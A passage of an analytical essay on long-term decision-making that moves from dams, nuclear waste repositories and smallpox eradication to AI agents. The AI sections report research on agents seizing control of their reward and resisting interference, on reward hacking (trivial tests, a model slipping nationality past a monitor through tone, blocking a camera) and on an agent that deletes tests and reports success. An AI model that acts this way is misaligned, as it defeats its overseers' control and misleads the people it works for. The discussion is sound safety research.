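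The other criticism is that the industry has learned a lot since 1934. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Big dams still bad news, says report*, the researchers disagreed, saying that dams then under construction were running over budget about as badly as those of the 1970s. They also said that Brazil's Itaipu dam, which cost 240% more than planned, would probably never pay back its costs. That is a long-range forecast too, and a study of costs can't settle it, because it depends on what Itaipu's electricity will be worth for as long as the turbines run.

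### A repository for a hundred thousand years

Used nuclear fuel remains dangerous for so long that no company or government can expect to outlast it. Finland plans to bury its used fuel in Onkalo, a network of tunnels on the island of Olkiluoto. Workers will seal the fuel in canisters of iron and copper, lower them 400 to 450 metres into the bedrock and pack clay around them. *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (eNCA, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the Finnish government granted an operating licence to Posiva, the company that runs the site, 22 years after construction began.

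Posiva has not buried any fuel yet. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the nuclear regulator must inspect the plant before it can start, and the company has given no start date. Posiva will then bury about 3,300 canisters, at most 60 a year, until some time in the 2120s. After that it will fill in and close the tunnels, and the state will take over responsibility for the fuel.

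The developer, Posiva, makes its forecast in the safety case, a set of documents in which it argues that the barriers will keep radioactivity away from people. ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) reports Posiva's claim that the sealed canisters and a few metres of rock will contain the radiation for at least 100,000 years. HeadTopics' *Finlandia* (2026) reports that the regulator considered periods of up to a million years. Nobody alive today will find out whether these forecasts were right. By comparison, the longest political forecasts that Tetlock scored covered 25 years.

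Still, rock is easier to predict than politics. The rock under Olkiluoto is stable and lets little water through, and the area has hardly any earthquakes. The design also does not rely on any single prediction. Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026) quotes a Finnish official saying that safety depends on the canister, the clay and the bedrock together, so one of them can perform worse than expected without exposing anyone. The weak point is human behavior, because no geologist can predict whether somebody who doesn't know what lies below will drill there in forty thousand years.

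Posiva was still revising its case long after it applied for the licence in 2021. It replaced the type of clay in its original plans with another, and in December 2025 the regulator, STUK, had not yet finished assessing how this would affect long-term safety. STUK's statement *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* described long-term safety as the main remaining uncertainty. In August 2026 STUK concluded that the plans met the requirements. Such a late change need not mean that a 100,000-year forecast is worth little, because the regulator raised its questions while every canister was still above ground, when a mistake is easiest to correct.

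In 2006 France's Parliament chose the same method, deep disposal, but required by law that it stay reversible for a hundred years, according to the campaign blog nuclear-news' *Cigéo* (2026). France plans to bury 83,000 cubic metres of waste 500 metres below Bure, in the east of the country, in a project called Cigéo. A public inquiry in the summer of 2026 ended with a favourable opinion, but the government has yet to authorise the project, according to Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026).

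La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo* counts 1,528 public contributions in favour and 1,548 against. The inquiry commissioners gave their approval with two reservations. They want Parliament to receive a review of reversibility every five years and the pilot phase to be limited to 6,000 waste packages. They also recommended more research on long-term storage as an alternative.

In both countries the companies that produced the waste are supposed to pay for burying it, so the people who used the electricity bear much of the cost. This is fairer than the arrangement at Kariba. The French state now puts its country's bill at 33.36 billion euros, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires*, and the first waste will not arrive before 2050. The people who live above the waste, now and in the future, bear the remaining risk.

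### Close the tunnels or keep them open?

The case for final closure starts from who had the benefit. People alive now used the electricity, so they should deal with the waste instead of handing it on. Fuel in a cooling pool needs guards, pumps and money in every generation. Suppose that a society has a 90% chance of looking after such a store properly for a century, and that each century's chance is independent of the others. The chance that people will look after it for *n* centuries in a row is then

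0.9ⁿ

That is about 35% for a thousand years and less than one in 37,000 for ten thousand. Assuming a constant chance is crude, but any recurring risk will produce the same pattern. A repository that is safe without guards does not depend on these odds.

The case for retrievability, which means keeping the waste within reach, rests partly on how little we know about the next century. Scientists might discover that the clay contains the waste less well than expected, learn to make the waste harmless, or find a use for the fuel. People would then want to get it out, and quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open while we learn more, is a reason to let them. Another argument is respect for later generations, who cannot vote on the repository now. Leaving them a decision to make is the closest we can come to asking them.

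Defenders of closure reply that a tunnel left open so that waste can be taken out can also let in water, or someone who wants plutonium for a bomb. If the country collapses while the tunnels are open, there may be nobody left to close them.

Both sides can appeal to the interests of the same future people. Engineers could still dig down to the canisters after closure, though at great expense, so the two policies differ mainly in who pays to keep retrieval possible or to carry it out. After closure, the cost falls on whichever generation wants the waste back, whereas if the tunnels stay open, every generation pays to guard them, including those content to leave the waste alone.

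A limited period of reversibility therefore looks sensible. On the figures above, a society has a 90% chance of guarding the tunnels for one century, and the first faults in a new design are likely to show up early. Finland will have something similar in practice, because Onkalo will take about a century to fill and Posiva must submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years, though each canister becomes harder to recover once workers have packed clay around it. A government with an equally good safety case would be just as farsighted but less wise if it sealed everything in twenty years and never checked it again.

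### Smallpox

In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was still killing about two million people a year. Vaccinators stopped trying to reach everybody and concentrated on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the organisation declared the disease eradicated.

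A rule against irreversible acts would have forbidden eradicating smallpox, yet almost everyone thinks eradication was wise. The obvious reason is that smallpox itself caused irreversible harm. It killed roughly three in ten of those who caught the severe form and left many survivors scarred or blind. No later generation would plausibly want it back, so the campaign removed a choice that hardly anyone could value.

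The forecast was also easier than its long horizon suggests. The campaign's leaders had to predict that the virus would die out if it stopped spreading from person to person. They had good reason to think so, because smallpox had no known animal host, its rash made cases easy to spot, and one vaccination protected people for years. They did not have to know what the twenty-second century would be like, because a world without smallpox is better in almost any future one can describe.

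Most of the people who bore the campaign's burdens also shared in its benefits. The vaccine killed about one person in a million, but it protected those who took it, and the poorest countries had the most to gain. The campaign did worse on consent. In its last years in South Asia, some teams broke into houses and vaccinated people by force. The result does not rule out a complaint from those people, even if many of them would otherwise have caught the disease.

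Eradication has caused a smaller harm since then. Smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, a related and usually milder disease, and most countries stopped giving it once smallpox had gone. From January 2022 to July 2026 there were 190,683 confirmed mpox cases and 529 deaths, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). Even if ending smallpox vaccination caused all of those deaths, smallpox killed far more people in a single day in 1967. Countries can also restart vaccination, so that part of the decision was always reversible.

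### The last stocks of the virus

Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially hold live smallpox virus. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which the member states of the World Health Organization vote, recommended destroying both stocks by June 1999. It has repeatedly postponed the destruction, and governments still disagree about whether to go ahead.

Those who want to keep the smallpox stocks point out that scientists have used them to test antiviral drugs and newer vaccines. If an unknown laboratory or a hostile state has also kept the virus, the world may need better drugs and vaccines, and nobody can be sure which experiments will matter. Those who want to destroy the stocks reply that researchers already have the virus's genetic sequence and that any stock can leak. The last person to die of smallpox, a medical photographer in Birmingham in 1978,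 worked in a building where scientists were studying the virus.

Each side can claim to be avoiding something irreversible. If the chance of an escape were one in 10,000 a year and an escape would kill a million people, keeping the virus would cause an expected 100 deaths a year. To justify this, the research would have to save more than 100 lives a year. These figures are invented, and nobody has good grounds for better ones, so the calculation mainly shows which quantities the two sides would have to agree on.

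In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. If someone could do the same with smallpox, we would lose less by destroying the stocks, because researchers could recreate the virus in an emergency. Destruction would also protect people less, because a terrorist might recreate it too. This weakens the arguments both for keeping the stocks and for destroying them. But destruction would still remove the risk of a leak from the two laboratories, which two governments control and everyone in the world is exposed to.

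### Where the tests conflict

Doing better on one test sometimes means doing worse on another. With nuclear waste, reversibility conflicts with fairness to later people, because later generations must guard any store that can be reopened. Reversibility can also conflict with a long horizon. A government that builds only what it can easily remove will build few reservoirs, so some towns will run short of water in fifty years.

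Consulting people takes time, and during an epidemic people die in the meantime. Smallpox was killing two million people a year, so if a month of hearings before the campaign had delayed eradication by a month, about 170,000 more people would have died. Eradication also leaves little room for people to refuse vaccination, since a few unvaccinated households can keep an outbreak going. A town that wants a dam may have a hard dry season, but it can usually wait a year while the council talks to the villagers, and the World Commission on Dams argued that negotiation saves effort by eliminating bad projects early.

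Ranking the tests does not reliably settle such conflicts. If a long horizon comes first, the planners of the Kariba Dam did well, because they planned for decades of electricity. Putting reversibility first would have ruled out eradicating smallpox. Forbidding only irreversible harm would fix that problem, but it would not settle how to store nuclear waste, because a leak from a sealed repository and a theft from an open one could both do lasting damage.

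Putting the affected parties first works best, but no fixed ranking of the three tests gives a plausible verdict in every case. Kariba fails under this ranking. The smallpox campaign passes if putting the affected parties first means weighing people's complaints fairly, since nobody had a stronger complaint than a person about to die of the disease, but it fails if everyone must consent. The ranking also doesn't settle when to close the tunnels, because we might owe the same people both relief from a burden and the freedom to choose. The planners still have to judge how much each consideration matters to the particular decision.

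### Chosen cases and hindsight

Three cases can illustrate how the tests work but can't prove that the tests pick out wise decisions. People tend to choose clear examples, and most long-term decisions are less clear than the smallpox case. Even the larger studies were selective. Ansar and colleagues could include only dams with reliable records of cost and schedule, and the commissioners examined about 1,000 dams, a small fraction of the total.

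Hindsight also makes a bad forecast look more foolish than it was. According to Water Power Magazine, Bent Flyvbjerg, one of the researchers on the cost study, said that experts who forecast megaprojects can be grouped into "fools" and "liars". A single dam going over budget doesn't show that its forecaster was either, because even a careful engineer may run into bad rock.

The record of many dams is better evidence. About three quarters of 245 dams, or 184, went over budget. If the errors were only bad luck, and dams were as likely to come in under budget as over it, we would expect about 122 overruns, give or take about 8. Dams in the same country tend to miss their budgets in the same direction, which widens the expected range, but luck is still a poor explanation for so large a gap.

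Dams can also go over budget when nobody involved is foolish or dishonest. Suppose that honest engineers estimate the costs of a hundred possible dams, some too high and some too low. Governments will tend to build the dams that look cheap, which disproportionately includes those whose costs were underestimated. Most of the finished dams could then go over budget even though the hundred estimates were right on average. A wise planner would allow for this, but failing to do so is a subtle mistake.

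Success can distort our judgement too. In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved the expanded smallpox campaign by only two votes. The doubters had good reasons, because the World Health Organization had been trying to eradicate malaria since 1955 and was failing. It gave up that goal in 1969. Scientists were still checking in the 1970s whether monkeys carried smallpox. If monkeys had carried it, the smallpox campaign would probably have failed as well, however good the reasons for starting it.

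## Would planning further ahead make an artificial agent wise?

Developers often have to choose a number for how much the future matters to an artificial agent, whereas a water minister can stay vague about how much the year 2100 matters to her. This makes artificial agents a useful test of the foresight view, because developers can lengthen an agent's horizon, change nothing else, and see whether it behaves better.

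### How a horizon gets into a machine

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward at each step, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Developers usually train it to maximise the expected sum of its present and future rewards, multiplying each future reward by a discount factor δ once for every step of delay. This is the earlier formula for V, with rewards in place of benefits and steps in place of years.

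The discount factor implies a rough horizon. Suppose the agent will receive a reward of 1 at every step forever. The discounted total is

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.99, the total is 100, the same as if the agent counted the next 100 rewards in full and ignored the rest. Its effective horizon is therefore about 100 steps. If δ is 0.999, the horizon is about 1,000 steps, and if δ is 0, it is one step. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, and when δ is 0.99 they make up about 37% of the total.

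A step can be any length. With a δ of 0.99, a robot that chooses a movement ten times a second looks about ten seconds ahead, while an agent that makes one investment a month looks more than eight years ahead.

The "time horizons" that researchers publish for AI systems measure the longest task a system can finish with a certain reliability, often 50%, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need. They don't measure how much weight the system gives to later consequences. An agent could finish a week's worth of programming while giving no weight to how the program affects anyone afterwards, and another agent with a δ of 0.9999 could fail at a ten-minute task because it misread a form.

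The length of task an agent can finish depends largely on how often it makes mistakes and whether it recovers from them. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct errors, it will complete a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as before, but here 0.99 measures skill instead of concern for the future. Real agents fail less predictably. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a test in which language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of errors and rarely recovered from it.

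The same survey describes one way long tasks can make an agent less careful. An agent that condenses its notes to save memory may drop a safety instruction it received at the start, because the instruction looks irrelevant until the agent breaks it.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

A language model can also write out a long chain of reasoning without comparing where different actions would lead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning is not planning, and reports that agents did better on long tasks when they used an explicit planning method. One might expect them to do even better if they could see an action's results before taking it.

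In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator to nine models that handle both images and text. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way around a house, control a robot arm, and push boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. For these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so it correctly showed what an action would do. The researchers compared agents that were not told about the simulator with agents that could use it at any time.

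| Model | Share of tasks where it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
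| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available, and the one that used it almost every time declined the most. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by a point or two on average, although GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. When the researchers required agents to simulate every action before taking it, average success fell on all four tasks. The researchers also tested the models on questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Most models rarely used it, GPT-5 never did, and accuracy barely changed.

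Some agents kept making new plans without getting anywhere. Others used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made rather than to compare several options. Agents that used the simulator more often also succeeded less often, but this may only be because they used it more on hard tasks.

The study did not include Claude or Gemini models, and its nine models are now more than a year old, so newer agents may use a simulator much better. Still, the tested agents could get a correct forecast whenever they asked, and most gained nothing from it. The "choosing accordingly" part of the foresight view is a separate skill from forecasting, and an agent can lack it even when its forecasts are perfect.

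### When patience makes an agent dangerous

An agent that does use its forecasts well raises a more serious worry. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warned about what they call long-term planning agents. In a podcast interview with Michael Cohen, Kraus gave the article's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and prefer whichever one it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

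Their argument starts from an agent that maximises its reward and whose owners may withhold that reward. If the agent can take control of whatever supplies the reward, it has a strong incentive to do so and to stop people from interfering. In the interview, Cohen listed the assumptions behind a more technical version of the argument. The agent understands the world at least as well as people do. It gathers information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. It can't rule out that tampering with its reward would get it more reward, and trying this out wouldn't have extreme downsides. Finally, a takeover is possible.

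A small calculation shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step by following instructions. It could instead spend 50 steps earning nothing while it takes control of the reward, and then collect 2 per step forever. Taking control is worth more when

2δ⁵⁰ > 1, or δ > 0.986

With a δ of 0.98, following instructions is worth 50 and taking control is worth about 36, so the agent follows instructions. With a δ of 0.99, the figures are 100 and about 121, so it takes control. Both agents have the same abilities and make the same forecast.

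In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience makes a selfish agent more honest because its victim can punish it later. Here, patience makes a selfish agent less honest because nobody can punish it once it is in control. Hobbes's reply to the Fool, that no usurper can reasonably expect to succeed, depends on people being roughly equal in strength and wit.

A defender of the foresight view can say that the agent does harm because it pursues only reward, not because it plans far ahead, and that with a better goal a long horizon would be an advantage. For example, an agent that reliably looked after a store of nuclear waste for centuries would be very useful. Cohen agrees. He told Kraus that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build them. The defender is right that a long horizon is not harmful in itself, but has also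 conceded that a longer horizon improves an agent only if the agent's goal is already good.

People are another possible counterexample, since we make long-term plans and many of us would refuse to enter a machine that gave us pleasant experiences. Cohen agrees that his assumption about tampering is much less plausible for humans, and says we don't understand the brain well enough to explain the difference. So long-range planning need not make an agent seize its reward, but knowing this does little to help someone build a safe planner.

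Testing may not settle whether a particular agent is safe. Developers can't give a capable agent a real opportunity to escape, because the agent might take it. They could offer a fake opportunity, but an agent that recognised the test would have good reason to behave well until it was over. Cohen and colleagues therefore proposed that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

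Cohen admitted that such a ban would catch some harmless systems. Officials would also have to decide how long a horizon is too long, and an agent's horizon may be hard to judge from outside. *Position* (2025) suggests regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which inspectors could observe more easily.

Other researchers also worry about long-term planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that any plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time, so a system that can't plan that far ahead is less dangerous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several such arguments, including one that lists long-term planning, deception and programming among the abilities that could help an AI system evade human control. Smaller-scale experiments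 have tested whether a longer horizon makes an agent more likely to cheat.

### Making an agent shortsighted on purpose

Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and tries to maximise only the reward it gets during the current session. If someone in the room wants to leave, the session ends before the door opens. The agent might understand how its advice will change the world outside, but those changes can't affect its reward for the session. It is an odd case for the view that foresight makes an agent wise, because the agent is safer for ignoring consequences it can foresee.

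Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a less restrictive version of this idea at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, which is when an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. In particular, they were concerned with cheating that takes several steps, where an early action makes a later one pay off. Ordinary training can reinforce such a plan even if no human understands it. With MONA, developers train the agent to maximise only

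reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer bases approval on how useful the step seems likely to be later. The agent can still learn to do things that have long-term benefits, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are a good idea.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed the tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, so bad code could pass them. Under MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests the researchers kept back.

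Another model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. It almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

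The most direct test of the planning horizon used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, where the camera would detect it and end the session. But the agent could collect the reward twice by first blocking the camera with a box, then getting both boxes into the hole. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more likely it was to block the camera. When it optimised only one step ahead and had good guidance from the overseer, it pushed in one box as intended.

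This is good evidence that a longer horizon can make an agent behave worse when its reward is flawed. But it comes from a toy grid, and the experiments with language models had only two steps. The shortest horizon also isn't always best, because the agent on the grid needed a somewhat longer one to do the task well when the overseer's guidance was poor.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether a step is a good idea. MONA also rules out brilliant plans that people can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought it would matter mainly for much more capable ones. In *The loss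 of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) sees the same drawback in other remedies, such as training an agent to imitate people or to judge each act by its worst plausible result. All of them seem to reduce what a system can do, so he thinks countries will have to coordinate to stop developers from abandoning them.

MONA relies on the person overseeing the agent, rather than the agent itself, to judge long-term consequences. That makes sense if we trust the person's values more than the agent's reward, but the person's limits then also constrain the agent. An overseer who can't predict the next fifty years will approve steps that turn out badly, and one who never thinks of the villagers will approve flooding their valley.

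### Chang's three axes

In all three MONA experiments, the reward left out something that mattered, and nothing in the agent's design made it check for omissions. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, argues that this kind of failure is a lack of wisdom, which more intelligence will not reliably fix. In his terms, an intelligent system optimises the goal it is given, while a wise one asks whether the goal is worth optimising. He imagines a coding agent told to clean up a project's files. It deletes the tests, removes some inconvenient files and reports success. The project looks tidier, but its programmers can no longer test it for faults.

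Chang rejects the foresight view. Defining wisdom as long-horizon prediction, he writes, "captures one axis but ignores affected parties and irreversible loss". His three axes are the temporal horizon over which an agent counts consequences, the relational boundary around the people it counts, and the point beyond which nobody can compensate for a loss or safely undo it. They closely match the three tests applied to the reservoir. An agent that considers only the horizon can sacrifice other people, one that considers only other people can end up in disaster along with them, and one that cares only about avoiding ruin may never act. He wants the system to state all three assumptions before it acts, and to record and justify any decision to set one of them to zero.

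Chang proposes placing a layer of four components above the system's optimiser. Suppose a town asks a planning agent for the cheapest water supply.

- The Structural Utility Transform would rewrite the goal before planning starts, so that it covered the next century, the villagers upstream, and the fact that the flooding would be permanent.
- The Moral Admissibility Interface would check whether a plan had proper authority behind it, whether it excluded anyone affected, and whether people could still contest it later.
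- The Arbitration and Escalation Controller would handle conflicts between these checks. It could revise the goal, refuse, refer the decision to people, or choose a reversible stopgap such as mending the pipes.
- The Value Revision Channel would let people change the rules through legitimate procedures, while protecting some rules from changes made under pressure, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast.

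Together, the components would produce a six-part description of a proposed action, which Chang calls a wisdom tuple. Three parts correspond to the axes: whether the horizon is long enough, whether the goal takes account of everyone affected, and whether the action avoids irreversible loss. The other three are whether the action is morally admissible, whether any changes to the rules are legitimate, and whether the right people can inspect the system's reasoning.

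Chang refuses to add these up into a single wisdom score, because a good result on one part could then make up for a bad result on another. The total for Plan A had the same problem, since the town's gains hid each villager's loss. In his design, the controller may rank only plans that have passed a separate threshold on every part and have not been vetoed.

This protects the villagers better than a total does, but it only postpones some of the trade-offs. Somebody has to set the thresholds. A strict threshold for irreversible loss might have blocked the eradication of smallpox, but one that relaxes as the benefits grow lets the town outweigh the village again. Chang also says that when no option passes every check, the system should choose the "least-violating" temporary action and refer the problem to people. To find that action, the system must compare, say, a small irreversible loss with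 a larger failure to consult, which is the kind of comparison across parts that the separate thresholds were meant to avoid.

Nobody can yet test how well the design handles such cases. Chang gives no formulas for the six parts and reports no experiments. He writes the Structural Utility Transform as a mathematical function but doesn't define what it does. He supports his argument with eight cases, including Ulysses, a surgeon, a whistleblower and social media companies that maximise users' attention. Chang acknowledges that the design's effectiveness is "a claim, not a demonstration", and leaves the formulas and experiments for later work.

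### Would enough intelligence do the same job?

Chang argues mainly against the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent is already wise, which he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis. On this view, a highly intelligent agent will look far ahead, consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses, because doing so helps it achieve whatever goal it has. It would therefore not need a separate layer for wisdom.

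There are good reasons to think so. An agent that cares only about expected value will sometimes wait to keep an option open, and a selfish agent will often keep its promises because it needs allies. The coding agent also looks rather stupid, since a better one would realise that a programmer who asks for a tidy project doesn't want to lose the tests.

Chang replies that an agent with a fixed goal won't start to question the goal just because it becomes better at achieving it. If someone tells a perfect optimiser to make as many paperclips as possible, it will turn the universe into paperclips. His argument is convincing if intelligence means skill at achieving a given goal, but his opponent may use the word more broadly, to include working out what is worth doing. In that sense, the paperclip maker lacks part of intelligence.

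His other main argument uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that intelligence and final goals are logically independent, so an agent with any level of intelligence could have any final goal, however terrible. Chang argues that this thesis is true, and that it would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. He concludes that intelligence does not imply wisdom.

The orthogonality thesis, which holds that goals and intelligence are independent, does not prove as much as Chang needs. Because it concerns only what is possible, it refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but not the weaker claim that intelligent systems will usually turn out wise in practice, given how people build and train them. Someone who thinks that sufficiently intelligent agents would recognise and pursue what is good will reject the thesis, and Chang does little to defend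 it.

The thesis that intelligence suffices, as Chang describes it, is also compatible with orthogonality. It holds that an agent with any goal will consider affected parties because they matter to its success. A paperclip maker could plan a million years ahead, predict how every human would react, and take great care never to lose a factory it could not rebuild. In a sense it would then have all three axes, but it would consider people only as obstacles or tools.

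To exclude this agent, Chang has to add that a wise agent counts other people's losses as losses, even when they don't affect its goal. That is a moral claim, and the case of the villagers who can't retaliate supports it much better than orthogonality does. Orthogonality then becomes useful, because it implies that intelligence alone can't guarantee this concern for others.

Even then, Chang would not have shown that developers should build wisdom as a separate layer. Two qualities can vary independently, as kindness and cleverness do in people, without sitting in separate parts of a system. Chang accepts that wisdom and intelligence may share the same computation, and that a system trained on human deliberation may learn to reason in ways that look wise. He wants a separate layer because such reasoning may fail in unfamiliar situations or when someone attacks the system. This is a sensible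 precaution, but only experiments could show whether the layer would hold up any better.

He also argues that wisdom can exist without continuous intelligence. Ulysses didn't have to think clearly while the Sirens sang, because the ropes held him. But he had to think clearly beforehand to know he would need them.

Finally, Chang points out that language models have become far more capable over several years but still flatter users and make things up. He doesn't report whether they do so less often than before, and his opponents can say that these models are not yet intelligent enough. The loan experiment is better evidence for his side, because the model became more skilful with more training and used that skill to get information past the monitor. If the reward leaves out what matters, greater ability may only make an agent better at pursuing the wrong thing.

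### Wisdom as knowing how to think about a problem

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues focus instead on problems that no calculation can solve, which they think are the ones people need wisdom for. The values at stake may have no common scale, nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, or the world may change so much that past experience is a poor guide. The team includes Grossmann, who measures wise reasoning in people, and Yoshua Bengio, who worked with Cohen on the article about long-term planning agents.

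For such problems people use rules of thumb, stories about how things might turn out, and formal methods. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". Johnson and colleagues therefore emphasise metacognition, the monitoring and managing of one's own thinking. It includes the habits that raise a person's score on Grossmann's measure, such as intellectual humility, as well as checking whether one's usual approach fits the case. For example, a leading heart specialist might consult a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better.

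On this account, foresight is useful only if an agent knows how much to rely on it, so forecasting well would not be enough. The look-ahead study supports this, because its agents had an accurate simulator but often could not decide when to use it, what to ask it, or when to stop simulating and act. Chang would add a layer above the agent's reasoning, whereas Johnson and colleagues want to improve the reasoning itself, for instance by rewarding a model only when both its answer and its choice of strategy are right.

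Metacognition could also make an agent more careful about people and about permanent harm. Johnson and colleagues suggest a bias towards inaction, in which an agent avoids anything that might be harmful by any of several conflicting human standards. They would rather teach an AI system the right strategies than the "right" values, partly because people disagree about values and today's may be mistaken. They also want institutions such as governments and markets to keep AI systems in check, as those institutions do with people.

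Measuring success would be difficult. Johnson and colleagues propose giving AI systems the kind of social dilemmas that psychologists use with people and having raters judge their reasoning. They recognise that a system could get good ratings for the wrong reasons. Swartwood's worry about the clever undergraduate applies even more strongly to a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of answers that sound wise.

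Another objection is that an agent could reason wisely in this sense and still have bad goals. One of their own examples is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and works out why, so that he can prevent it. Ron's method would work just as well for a candidate who planned to abolish elections. Aristotle would call that cleverness rather than wisdom. Under Chang's framework, an agent should at least ask whether to pursue its goal, while Ron can be humble about his forecasts without ever doubting his client.

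Johnson and colleagues leave open whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends, but they offer some grounds for hope. People with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and most psychological accounts treat concern for others as central to wisdom. Johnson and colleagues suggest this may be because serving the common good is often the best policy even for a selfish person, who has to deal with the same partners again and protect his reputation.

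But that is Hobbes's answer to the Fool, and it likewise doesn't cover cases where people can't retaliate. The link between metacognition and kindness in humans may also come from things that AI systems lack, such as growing up in a family and depending on others. Johnson and colleagues admit that wisdom in AI might differ sharply from wisdom in people.

They conclude that wise AI "must surely be preferable to folly". That is hard to dispute if an agent has decent goals. But if its goals are bad, its folly may protect everyone else, because an overconfident agent that never checks its plans is more likely to fail.

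## How can an artificial agent be made to weigh other people and irreversible actions?

Chang left the formulas for his three axes to later work, but other researchers had already written some for two of them, other people and irreversible loss. They started from a common problem in reinforcement learning. Someone who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room probably won't think to penalise it for breaking a vase on the way. The broken vase is a side effect, a change an artificial agent makes to the world that its objective neither requires nor penalises. Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so these researchers looked for a penalty that would discourage side effects without naming each one.

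### Keeping other states within reach

The simplest penalty for irreversible actions would apply whenever the agent could no longer return to its starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows why this is too crude. An agent that has broken one of a hundred vases has already incurred the full penalty, so the penalty gives it no reason to spare the rest. And if irreversible actions were forbidden outright, the agent could never make an omelette, because it can't undo breaking the eggs.

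They proposed a measure called relative reachability. At each step the agent gets

task reward − β × average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(now, *s*), 0)

Here R(x, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state *s*. It is 0 if the agent can never get there and 1 if it is already there. The baseline is a state to compare the present with, and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows as the agent puts more states out of reach. With a suitable β, the reward for making an omelette is greater than the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase aren't worth the penalty for breaking it.

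Suppose a room contains two vases, nothing else in it matters, and R is 1 for any state the agent can eventually reach. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are four states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5β, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for 0.75β. With a hundred vases, the penalty is still 0.5β for breaking one and almost exactly β for breaking all of them, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized only about twice as much as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which would help, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

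The baseline, the state with which an agent compares the present, was surprisingly hard to choose. In one small grid world used for testing, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. Agents that used the starting state as their baseline took the sushi off the belt, because nobody could bring it back once he ate it. In another grid world, agents earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Some compared the present with what would have happened if they had never acted. They collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase was broken in that baseline.

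Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment worked best. With this baseline, relative reachability passed both tests and a third, in which the agent had to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. But the baseline can fail when doing nothing is harmful. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. The exact method is also impractical outside small grids, because the agent has to work out how to get from every state to every other.

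### Keeping other goals within reach

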